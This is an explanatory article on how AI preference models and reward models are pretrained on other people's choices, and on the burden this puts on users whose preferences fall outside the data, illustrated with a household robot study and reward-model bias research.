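# Whose preferences AI systems are pretrained on, and what happens to people outside them

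## How preference models are pretrained, and three ways to fall outside the data

Many AI systems learn what people want from other people's recorded choices before they serve a particular user. Imagine that Ruth keeps a kosher kitchen, with meat plates and dairy plates in separate cupboards. Her new household robot unloads the dishwasher and stacks all the plates together by size, because most of the people in its training data prefer that. She moves the dairy plates, but the next evening the robot stacks by size again and she has to move them again. Her neighbour, who has always stacked by size, bought the same robot and has never had to teach it how to put plates away.

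Chatbots, recommender systems and some assistive devices work on the same principle. The record of choices is a preference dataset, and the people who made the choices are its annotators: paid raters, volunteers, or customers whose selections a company keeps. Learning from that record before meeting the user is pretraining. (Engineers also use the word for a language model's training on general text, which is a separate and earlier stage.)

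### Collect, fit, adapt

Developers begin by showing an annotator two or more outputs for the same situation, such as two answers to a question or two ways of filling a shelf, and recording which one the annotator picks. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert explains that developers ask for comparisons because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. What annotators can record depends on the interface. Anthropic's early interface gave them an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let them declare one. Most developers then reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected output. Robot researchers often collect demonstrations or physical corrections instead.

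Next, the developers fit a model to the choices. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are scores for the two outputs, and only the difference between them matters. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer a picture of a cupboard with the plates sorted by size (A) to one with the plates in two separate sets (B), a difference of 1.39 reproduces that split, since 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)) is 0.80. The scores could be 1.39 and 0, or 11.39 and 10. With many thousands of pairs, the fitting procedure searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A neural network that has learned to produce such scores, called the reward model, can rate arrangements no annotator saw.

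In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method ChatGPT made widely known, a language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The part of a system that chooses what to say or do is called its policy, which here is the language model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. It matters just as much whose choices these methods use.

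The formula has no term for who made each choice, so the 20 people who wanted separate sets only make the difference in score somewhat smaller. According to Lambert, that one number also mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the annotator's culture and whatever choices the interface encouraged. The classical theorem that lets economists represent a person's preferences by a single utility number requires those preferences to be complete and consistent. But he points out that preferences drift during labelling and change with the framing of the question.

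Robots often use a simpler score. The designer chooses some features of a situation, such as how far the arm is from the table, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The features determine what the robot can take into account, and the weights represent the preference.

Adaptation starts once a person begins using the system. When Ruth moves a plate, the software adjusts its weights so that her arrangement scores higher than the one she undid. A chatbot might adapt from a user's ratings of its answers. Zero-shot accuracy is how often the system is right about a user before adapting to them, and it was evidently much higher for the neighbour than for Ruth.

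### Representative data and coverage

People who worry about this usually ask for "representative" data, a word with several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) contrast two of them in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. In the strict sense, a representative dataset is a miniature of a population, with every group in its true proportion. In the other sense, called coverage, a dataset resembles Noah's Ark and includes at least one of each kind, in whatever number. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets in one track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, 66 appealed to coverage and only 15 to the miniature.

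The two can conflict, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found when they predicted Californians' income from US census data. They trained one model on a miniature of the state, 31,306 people matched to it by age, sex and race, and another on a coverage sample of the same size that deliberately favoured unusual people. The coverage sample raised the average squared error from 0.79 to 0.83, about 5 per cent. But it also reduced the difference between the distributions of predicted income for white people and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9 per cent of the data, by roughly a third. A second measure of the gap, which takes actual income into account, fell as well. A gentler way of sampling for coverage raised the average error by less than 1 per cent and narrowed the first gap by about a tenth. These figures are for income and can't be assumed to hold for preferences, but the same trade-off applies,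 because including more unusual people in a sample of fixed size leaves less room for typical ones.

A sample can't be a perfect miniature of the population anyway. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the hope for one to Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 and later compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. To be a perfect miniature, a sample would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. The census experiment matched on three traits, which made 54 cells. Adding ten yes-or-no traits would make 55,296 cells, more than the number of people in the sample.

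The traits that samplers match on also don't predict much about what people want. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a language model to predict how a person would rate something, given their demographic details, some of their earlier ratings, or no information about them. They tested it on people whose ratings were not used in training. Earlier ratings improved the predictions on all four of the large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. Demographics were available for three of the four, and they helped clearly only with political opinions, where party affiliation predicts a lot. Ruth's wish does follow from a demographic trait, her religion, but a sample matched on age, sex and race would include people like her only by luck.

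A sample can include the right people and still miss their preferences if none of the answers they are offered reflects them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among chatbot answers curated to span a range of values, from secular to traditional and from self-expression to economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive, in line with only 41 per cent of the human preference scores.

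This matters for datasets because developers normally get the options from such models, at most about four at a time. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets of four contained even one answer that leaned traditional. Another language model sorted the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80 to 91 per cent of the time, so the exact share is uncertain, but the shortage is too large to be a sorting error. Zhang and colleagues compare the annotator to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to choose between an apple and a banana. The dataset will record a preference for one of the two and look complete, and checking the annotators against the census will not reveal the problem.

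Whether annotators should resemble the population depends on their job. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, those who supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and those who have authority to decide on the public's behalf. Designers need a cross-section of the population if they claim the public's authority for their system, but not if they only want their own judgement extended. A dataset about household habits looks most like evidence of what people want, so a skewed sample is bad evidence about the people it leaves out.

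### Rare, absent, or impossible to express

Researchers call a user "out-of-distribution" when the training data represent their preferences poorly. A new user has contributed no training data but is not necessarily out-of-distribution, because they may want exactly what thousands of annotators wanted, as Ruth's neighbour did. Ruth is outside the data, and how far outside depends on what the dataset and the model contain.

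Suppose 20 of 1,000 households in the dataset keep two sets of plates, as Ruth does. If the software starts from the shares in the dataset, it gives her preference a probability of 2 per cent. Suppose also that each correction she makes is nine times as likely to come from someone who keeps two sets as from someone who does not. Her first correction then raises the probability to 16 per cent, her second to 62 and her third to 94. If 30 per cent of households had shared her habit, a single correction would have raised it to 79 per cent. Few real systems represent their guesses this neatly, but in general, the more confident the pretrained guess, the more evidence it takes to overturn it.

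If no household in the dataset keeps two sets, her preference is absent. In the calculation above it would start at zero and stay there however often she moves the plates, because multiplying zero by nine still gives zero. Software that adjusts weights can learn the pattern from her corrections, one plate at a time, provided it has a weight for each pairing of a plate with a shelf. Pretraining doesn't help her, though, and may slow the learning, since the weights start at other people's habits. A preference can be absent because nobody who holds it took part, or because, like the mamey, it was never on offer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset of chatbot preferences with a more representative sample than many such studies have, yet PRISM's participants came from only one African country, leaving out most of the continent.

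Last, the model may have no feature that could express what she wants. Suppose it describes a plate by size and material alone, and both of Ruth's sets are white china of the same size. No setting of the weights can give them different scores, so more corrections will not help. They may even do harm, because the learning algorithm has to attribute each correction to some feature it does have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body, but the robot's model leaves out distance from people, so a standard method treats the push as information about something else.

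*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes several such cases, tested on a real robot arm carrying a coffee cup. In one test, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the only feature the software could adjust was distance from the table. The standard method changed the weight on that distance, and the arm began to oscillate. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the model didn't include distance from their bodies either. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop. From one such path, the algorithm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

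That second result shows a limit of the remedy Bobu and colleagues proposed. Their method estimates how well any available setting of the weights explains a person's input, and barely changes the weights when none explains it well. With the upright cup, this stopped the arm from learning the wrong thing, although it still did not learn the right one. With the laptop, a wrong explanation fitted the input so well that the method did not detect the error.

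Researchers are still working on the problem in 2026. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot ask about the features that a person's teaching left unclear, but assumes that a list of candidate features already exists. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a related ambiguity, which is that a demonstration alone cannot show whether a person doesn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) revises the feature list itself, using the user's demonstrations and words. With such a system, Ruth might be able to add the missing feature by saying that the plates with the thin blue rim are for dairy, though that would be one more thing she had to explain.

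### What the user pays

Her explaining is part of the burden, which is everything a user has to do or put up with before the system fits them. It includes the questions they answer, the corrections they make, the time and effort this takes, and the errors in the meantime. The *User Burden Scale*, a questionnaire for computing systems in general, divides burden into difficulty of use, physical burden, time and social burden, mental and emotional burden, privacy, and money. Privacy is easy to overlook, but if the robot sends Ruth's corrections about her plates to the manufacturer, it discloses her religion.

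These burdens can replace one another, which makes the total hard to measure. One user may put effort into correcting every mistake while another has given up and lives with them, so a count of corrections would make the second user look perfectly content. Some errors also matter more than others. A cereal bowl on the wrong shelf is a nuisance, but in a kosher kitchen, a dairy plate put in the meat cupboard may be used to serve a roast. Two people with the same zero-shot accuracy can therefore carry quite different burdens.

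The concern about people outside the pretraining data comes from robotics. In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) asked whether the preferences in a dataset represent the larger population and how pretraining affects people who hold other preferences. Both questions apply to any system that learns from other people first.

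## A household robot pretrained on other people's tidying habits

Newman and colleagues raised those questions about their own system, BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human Agent Collaboration). It starts from other people's habits and learns where a particular person wants household objects to go. They tested it only in simulation, but it is simple enough that one can trace a single correction through it by hand and see where an unusual user's burden comes from.

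### How one correction changes the robot

The task is to put objects into an equal number of slots, one per slot. The person picks an object and the robot places it. If the person wanted it somewhere else, they move it, the robot updates its estimate of what they like, and the person picks the next object. Some earlier systems needed a full demonstration beforehand, which Newman and colleagues wanted to avoid because it requires the person to do the whole task themselves.

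The robot's estimate is a table of weights with a row for each object and a column for each slot. To place an object, the robot looks along its row and chooses the slot with the highest weight. Suppose that in the row for one of Ruth's dairy plates, a slot among the other large plates has a weight of 2.0, a slot in the dairy cupboard has 0.5, and all the others have 0. The robot puts the plate with the large plates, and Ruth moves it to the dairy cupboard. The table then changes by this rule:

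θ ← θ − α [φ(a_h)·φ(a_r) − φ(a_h)·φ(a_c)]

Here θ is the table, a_h is the object the person picked, a_r is the slot the robot chose, and a_c is the slot the person moved it to. The function φ turns an object or a slot into a list of zeros with a single 1, so each product picks out one cell of the table. The rule subtracts the learning rate, α, from the cell for the robot's choice and adds it to the cell for the person's. If α is 1, the weight for the slot among the large plates drops from 2.0 to 1.0 and the weight for the slot in the dairy cupboard rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so the robot will put this plate in the dairy cupboard next time. If the robot chose correctly, the two products are equal and the table doesn't change.

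The starting weights come from pretraining. Newman and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, on records of many simulated users tidying up. The network outputs a complete table based on a user's interactions so far, and training adjusts the network until its tables lead to the placements those users wanted. Once a new user's table exists, corrections change only the table, so that the robot can respond quickly. A large network can learn a whole population's habits, but updating it takes a lot of computation, and people dislike working with a robot that keeps pausing.

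### What the simulations found

For training, Newman and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of preferences from a population with four clusters, each a group of simulated people with similar habits. They drew another 100 sets for testing, and each of these test users tidied up 20 times. The task had three versions, with 5, 10 and 25 objects. The table below gives the share of correct placements for BLR-HAC's transformer and for a simple linear model trained on the same data. The random-guess column is calculated by assuming a guess among all the slots.

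| Objects and slots | Random guess | Linear model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 66.5% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| 25 | 4% | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Requiring the transformer to output its prediction as a table helped a great deal in the largest task. Without that requirement, it got only 16.0 per cent of the 25-object placements right.

Newman and colleagues call these figures zero-shot accuracy, but the term is a little generous. The transformer's weights weren't updated for each user, but its input could include up to 50 earlier steps by the same user, including where that user had moved things. Those steps could hint at which cluster the user belonged to. The model would probably be less accurate for a user with no earlier steps to draw on.

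Once corrections began to change its table, BLR-HAC kept its early lead over a table that started without pretraining. In the larger tasks, the table without pretraining still hadn't caught up after 20 rounds. BLR-HAC also did about as well as a transformer whose entire network the researchers fine-tuned between rounds. Updating the 25-object table takes 1,250 arithmetic operations, while updating the transformer takes about 400 million.

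The researchers then switched each user to a different, randomly chosen set of preferences after ten rounds, without telling the robot. Every method lost accuracy, but BLR-HAC lost the least. In the 25-object task, however, it recovered more slowly than the fine-tuned transformer, and only about as fast as the table that started without pretraining. Newman and colleagues think the transformer made better use of the larger amount of data in that task.

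The update rule suggests another reason. A correction changes two cells in one row, so moving a plate doesn't change the table's values for the other 24 objects. The paper opens with a picture of a robot that learns from one correction that its user likes blue things on the bottom shelf, and then places the next blue thing correctly. But the table tested in the paper has no entry for blue. Only the transformer can generalize from one object to another, and it has finished running before the table starts to change.

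### The ethics statement

Newman and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that pretraining relies on whichever subpopulations the dataset represents. They consider reducing unnecessary burden a critical part of assistance, and write that pretraining "necessarily minimizes" a person's burden when the dataset represents that person's preferences well. For everyone else, they point to how quickly BLR-HAC adapts. It may begin with no representation of an unusual preference, but it can learn one by interpreting what the person does. They hope that later work will find more general features or produce robots that learn how to learn preferences. Newman's doctoral thesis, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (2024), repeats the statement almost unchanged.

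The claim about well-represented people is mostly right, though "necessarily minimizes" is too strong. In the simulations, pretraining reduced the number of mistakes a typical test user had to correct, but even with clues from the user's earlier steps, the transformer got 59 per cent of placements wrong in the 25-object task. The test users were new to the model, but they were about as well represented as anyone could expect to be, because the researchers drew their preferences from the same kind of population as the training preferences.

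For the same reason, the experiments don't really test the answer for everyone else. Newman and colleagues remark that BLR-HAC starts off better than the linear model on test data "far from the initial distribution", but they average their results over all the test users and don't separately count the corrections that unusual users had to make. The remark also compares two models that had learned from the same population, while an outsider like Ruth would want to know whether she is better off with either of them than with a robot that has learned from nobody.

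The preference switch comes closest to answering Ruth, because the robot has a table full of one person's habits and has to serve someone who wants different things. BLR-HAC performed well with 5 and 10 objects and less well with 25, and a real kitchen has far more. The switch is still an imperfect match for Ruth's situation, because the new preferences were random and the old ones had come partly from ten rounds of corrections.

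### What a skewed starting point costs

In the earlier calculation, every correction Ruth made pointed towards her habit. This one allows for misleading corrections and estimates how many corrections in total a rare user should expect to make. Its numbers are also invented, and it does not describe BLR-HAC's own arithmetic.

Suppose there are two types of user, a common type that makes up 95 per cent of the dataset and a rare type that makes up 5 per cent. The robot uses those shares as its prior, or starting estimate of a user's type. Each correction fits the user's true type with probability 0.8 and the other type with probability 0.2. Some corrections are misleading. For example, Ruth might move her largest dairy plate to the bottom of its pile, which looks just like sorting by size. A correction that fits the rare type multiplies the odds that the user is that type by four (0.8 divided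 by 0.2), and one that fits the common type divides them by four.

A rare user starts with odds of 19 to 1 against her. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, she has a deficit of ln 19, or 2.94. Each correction recovers ln 4, or 1.39, four times out of five and loses the same amount one time in five, for an average gain of 0.83. Dividing 2.94 by 0.83 gives about 3.5, so she needs about 3.5 corrections on average to bring the robot to even odds. For the robot to favour her type, she needs three more fitting corrections than misleading ones, which takes five corrections on average.

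If only one person in a thousand were like her, cancelling the prior would take about 8.3 corrections. That is fewer than five extra corrections for someone fifty times rarer, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of her rarity. If the prior gave her type zero weight, no number of corrections would be enough. For a robot that works this way, including a type in the dataset at all matters much more than getting its share right, which is an argument for prioritizing coverage over matching the population's exact proportions.

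Meanwhile, pretraining spares the common user the same 3.5 corrections. With 19 common users for every rare one, the average number of corrections falls considerably, so a developer who looks only at the average will see an improvement.

With more than two types, the population prior can put a large number of people at a disadvantage. A robot with no data on how common each of K types is would give each a probability of 1/K. The population prior gives a user a better start than that only if their type's share is greater than 1/K. Suppose half of all households share one habit, and the other half divide equally among 25 other habits, with 2 per cent each. With 26 types, the break-even share is 3.8 per cent, so half of all households start out worse than they would with equal weights. Equal weights are still not a good design, because every household, including those with the popular habit,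 would start at only 3.8 per cent.

Pretraining can also help a rare user. The robot starts with the wrong guess about her because her type has a low weight, but the dataset does include a description of that type. If her type determines where all 25 objects go, the robot needs only about five corrections to favour the right arrangement for everything. Starting from a blank table, it would need about 24, one for each object it didn't happen to guess correctly. BLR-HAC can offer this shortcut only while its transformer is producing the table, because each later correction applies to a single object.

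### Why adjustable weights help, and where they fail

BLR-HAC can recover from a zero prior because its corrections add to weights instead of multiplying probabilities. No matter how low the dairy cupboard's weight for a plate is, enough additions will raise it above the others. This is the best argument for the ethics statement's answer to people outside the data, and it is sound for preferences that the table can express.

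The number of corrections needed depends on the starting weights and the learning rate. Suppose Ruth owns 12 dairy dishes, and pretraining has put each dish's usual slot 3 points ahead of its slot in the dairy cupboard. With a learning rate of 1, each correction reduces the gap by 2 points, so she has to correct every dish twice, or 24 corrections in all. Without pretraining, the table would have started with zeros everywhere, and she would have needed at most one correction per dish, or 12 in all.

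A higher learning rate helps Ruth. Newman and colleagues tried rates of 1, 5 and 10 for their linear models and used 10, at which a single correction closes a gap of up to 20 points. Ruth would need to correct each of the dishes above only once. But one careless placement can also overturn a habit that the robot had right. Simulated users don't make careless placements if their corrections follow directly from their preferences, but real people put things down in odd places when they are distracted.

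No learning rate helps when a person's preference depends on something the table leaves out. For example, someone might want all the mugs together and not mind which shelf they are on. On Monday the other mugs are on the right, so he moves a mug from left to right, and the table takes α from the left and adds it to the right. On Tuesday the other mugs are on the left, so he moves the mug back. The two corrections cancel out, leaving the table where it started, even though what he wants hasn't changed. Two people who share a kitchen and correct the robot in opposite directions would produce the same result, and the table doesn't record who made each correction. Newman's thesis mentions households that disagree about loading the dishwasher as a problem for future research.

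Wanting the mugs together is an ordinary preference. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of kitchens and living rooms, and found support for four reasons behind their choices. People put things where they fit the space, where they are easy to reach if used often, near other things used for the same task, and where most people would expect to find them. Fashae and colleagues turned each reason into a score and gave each person a weight for each score. The score for keeping related things together depends on the distance between every pair of objects, which a table of objects and slots cannot represent.

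Four weights are far quicker to learn than the 625 entries in a table for 25 objects and 25 slots. But the scores reflect other people's habits. To decide whether two objects belong together, the system uses an affinity between −1 and 1, which can come from demonstrations, usage statistics or general knowledge about objects. A negative affinity would lead the planner to keep Ruth's dairy and meat plates apart, as she wants. But if the affinities came from most people's kitchens, two dinner plates would probably have a high positive affinity. The more weight Ruth gave to keeping related things together, the more likely the robot would be to stack her meat and dairy plates in one pile.

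Newman's thesis examines a similar choice between two ways of describing objects. One gives every object its own row, as in BLR-HAC. The other uses rows for qualities such as material, shape and size, so a correction to a glass cup also affects a glass bowl. He tested both on simulated preferences that followed those qualities, then added increasing amounts of randomness. When preferences followed the qualities closely, the robot learned slightly faster with rows for qualities and could handle objects that were not in its training data. Rows for qualities can also express a rule like "all glass on top", which a table with a row per object cannot. As preferences became more random, the table with a row per object did better. Describing objects by their qualities therefore favours people whose habits follow the designer's list, while giving every object its own row lets the robot learn odder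 habits but means everyone has to teach it more.

Since a count of corrections treats trivial and serious errors alike, Newman used regret, which measures how much worse the robot's choice is by the user's own preferences. Researchers can calculate regret in a simulation because they wrote the simulated user's preferences, but they have to ask real people about theirs.

### Tests on real people's arrangements

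Two months after presenting BLR-HAC, its first author and three co-authors were much less optimistic about collecting preferences for particular tasks. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) write that models trained on datasets of such preferences often generalise poorly to people outside them, because individuals differ so much. They suggest starting from models trained on general internet data instead. To test this, they collected 995 table settings from 199 people in the United States, who chose from 125 plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons and arranged them on a picture of a table.

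An existing model trained on internet text and images had modest success at predicting each person's next setting from their earlier ones. In the version of the experiment that Newman's thesis reports, it chose the right object 3.7 per cent of the time when it saw none of the person's earlier settings, 9.0 per cent when it saw two, and 8.9 per cent when it saw four. Each category had 25 objects, so a random choice within the right category would have succeeded 4 per cent of the time. General knowledge of how people lay tables evidently helped very little in predicting which fork someone would pick. Because a wrong choice is not always a serious error, the researchers also estimated how far an arrangement could differ from a person's own before that person objected. By that measure, half of the model's predictions would probably be acceptable to at least 20 per cent of people.

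A year later, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. They hired 72 people online to arrange household objects in pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each person arranged six sets of objects in one of these places. The researchers then tested several models on people whose arrangements they had kept out of training. Depending on its design, a model could use five earlier arrangements by the same person, the objects already on the shelves, or both.

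Models trained on the other participants' arrangements placed between 23 and 37 per cent of objects correctly in the kinds of places they had trained on. The best method, which used a language model trained on general text and none of the other participants' arrangements, placed 59 per cent correctly. The trained models might have done much better with data from thousands of households. The 72 participants were spread over 15 places, about five people to each, and two of the models could learn only from the place where they would be tested. Still, anyone building a robot like BLR-HAC for real homes would begin with whatever data they could get, and here a small preference dataset worked poorly even for people recruited in the same way as its annotators.

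Ramachandruni and Chernova compared fridges arranged by their participants with fridges arranged by fixed rules, such as "put produce on the middle shelf". The participants were less consistent from one arrangement to the next and differed from one another in more varied ways. Many didn't mind which of two identical shelves held a group of items, as long as the items stayed together. The man with the mugs is therefore quite ordinary, and the preferences of simulated users drawn from four neat clusters are likely to be easier to learn than those of real people.

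The researchers also asked 108 raters to compare four models' arrangements with the target person's earlier ones. In the hardest type of layout, a grid of identical shelves, raters said in 27 per cent of responses that none of the four fully matched the person's preferences, compared with 17 per cent for a single column of shelves and 4 per cent for furniture with different kinds of surface. Some raters said they couldn't tell what the person wanted, so not all of these responses reflect failures of the models. Raters accepted most small departures but objected when an irrelevant object took up an easily reached shelf or a place with a special purpose, like the vegetable drawer. The raters were judging on behalf of strangers, who did not have to live with the models' arrangements.

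More recent work tries to limit personalisation to the objects that need it. For Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, 200 people reported where they keep 15 everyday objects and rated how fixed each object's place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). The robot's job is to find things, not tidy them, but it faces a similar choice between the population's habits and the individual's. Its estimate of where an object will be is a mixture:

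p = α · p(personal) + (1 − α) · p(population)

In this formula, α is the weight on the personal estimate, which comes from a model of how people with the user's personality traits behave. For objects with a fixedness of 4.3 or more, such as a toothbrush, α is 0 and the robot uses only the population's habits. At 3.8 or below, as with a phone charger, α is 1 and it uses only the personal estimate. Between these values α falls steadily as fixedness rises, so a fixedness of 4.05 gives the two estimates equal weight. In a blind comparison of the two kinds of prediction, participants favoured the personal ones mainly for objects with no fixed place.

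If that pattern holds for tidying, most people need to teach a robot about only some of their things, and the data can match where someone keeps their toothbrush but not where they keep their plates. But the rule is flawed because it relies on participants' ratings of how fixed an object's place is, and an object can have a fixed place in every home without having the same place in each. Ruth's dairy plates have as fixed a place as anything in her kitchen. If enough other people also kept their plates in a fixed place, the rule would set α to 0, and the robot would put Ruth's where other people keep theirs.

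A robot can avoid relying on other people's tidying habits by learning from each user separately. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, train a small model from scratch for each person and room, using a few of that person's own arrangements. This model has no population prior for the user to override, but everyone has to supply examples, including people like Ruth's neighbour, who would have needed to supply none with a pretrained robot. When the small model is unsure, the system consults a language model, so other people's ideas of a sensible arrangement still influence the cases that the user's own examples don't settle.

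Collin and Ayub wanted to test the system on people with unusual but consistent habits, such as someone who can only use the lower shelves. Large amounts of such data are hard to collect, so they had a language model invent 30 users of ten types, and they caution that this is not validated human preference data. Two years after BLR-HAC, the data on people with unusual habits, who are this section's main concern, is still largely simulated.

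Real corrections may also be less clear than simulated ones. In BLR-HAC a correction is always an object moved from one slot to another, while real people complain, point, sigh or leave the plate where it is. *Pack It My Way* (2026), on robots that pack objects to a person's liking, notes that in earlier studies one person usually taught one robot directly. Those studies did not isolate how an intermediary that passes on the feedback changes what the person communicates, or whether the person trusts the resulting behaviour. Both affect the burden on the person. Someone who doubts that the robot has understood will stand and watch it put away every plate, even if it no longer makes mistakes.

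## Whose opinions chatbot reward models favour

Chatbot annotators compare answers to questions that sometimes concern politics or religion, so their beliefs matter more than those of people who arrange plates for a robot. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons made by about 40 contractors. Among the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness came largely from crowdworkers in the United States, a small number of whom did most of the work.

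Details about annotators are worth having because demand for human data with rich demographic information exceeds supply, as Elle (2025) notes in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Sometimes there are no human annotators to describe. Starling, one of the reward models Elle tested, learned from AI feedback, meaning that a language model made the comparisons.

A reward model generalises from its annotators' choices to questions they never saw, so a list of the annotators wouldn't be enough to establish whose opinions it favours. Elle instead took finished reward models and measured whose survey answers their scores resemble.

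### From reward scores to opinions

Elle used 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, and offers four answers from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". A reward model can't fill in a questionnaire, but it can score text. Elle gave it the question with each answer in turn and converted the scores into shares:

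P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The shares can therefore be read as predictions of the proportion of annotators who would pick each answer.

Suppose the four scores are 1, 2, 1.5 and 0. The formula turns them into about 17, 47, 29 and 6 per cent. Suppose also that a group of people split 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent across the same options. To turn the first distribution into the second, 7 per cent of the answers have to move from the first option to the second, 25 per cent from the second to the third, and 14 per cent from the third to the fourth. That adds up to 0.46 steps per answer, called the Wasserstein distance. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3 steps, so the alignment between model and group is 1 − 0.46/3, or 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Elle averaged this figure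 over all the questions.

The measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling all four scores above would keep the answers in the same order, but the shares would become 9, 66, 24 and 1 per cent and the alignment would fall to 0.82. Reward models have no common scale, so some of the difference in alignment between two models may come from the scale of their scores rather than from opinions.

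### Which groups came closest

Elle ran seven open reward models between March and November 2024. Alignment varied more between models than between groups. Alignment with the pooled opinions of PRISM participants, for example, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models. The order of the groups was more consistent from model to model. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

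The finding about Southerners is less certain than the average correlation suggests. The models' rankings agreed closely on income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but much less on region (0.45) and education (0.42), the two traits that define the best-matched group. For citizenship, which has only two groups to rank, the correlation was 0.05, meaning that five models put one group first and two put the other first.

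Elle's comparison also doesn't rule out that reward models match some groups better because those groups are more divided. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would produce a nearly flat distribution, which would best match the most divided groups. On a question with four answers, a completely flat distribution has an alignment of 1 with a group that splits evenly, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 70, 20, 5 and 5. Several models could therefore rank the groups in the same order without sharing any opinions. This would help explain why people with extreme political views rank poorly, since they presumably agree with one another more than moderates do.

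Elle also tested prompts that told the reward models which group to represent. Some included a short biography, some an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and others a survey question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in. None of these reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most models did better without them. This gives little reason to expect that users will be better served by stating their age or religion, at least if the chatbot depends on a reward model of this kind.

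These were older open models, and Elle did not train any chatbots with them to see whether the ranking carried over. Elle also did not establish whether the ranking came from the annotators, the underlying language models, or the way the test turns scores into shares.

### Values that come from the language model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of general text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigate how much of that earlier training survives. ("Pretraining" in their title means the training on general text.)

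The researchers take a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, several of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

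To see whether this result held more widely, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 variations of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They used psychologists' lists of words related to agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing ever. The effect was medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

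The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, even before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also made the comparison in a second way, using the mathematics of RLHF. Training a language model against a reward r changes the probability of each answer y roughly like this:

new probability(y) ∝ old probability(y) × exp(β · r(y))

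Here β controls how strongly the reward counts. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the reward that would have turned one language model into another, which is proportional to log(new/old) plus a constant. But a very rare word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a huge reward, although either model would hardly ever use it. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each word's log ratio by the average of its two probabilities. For the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

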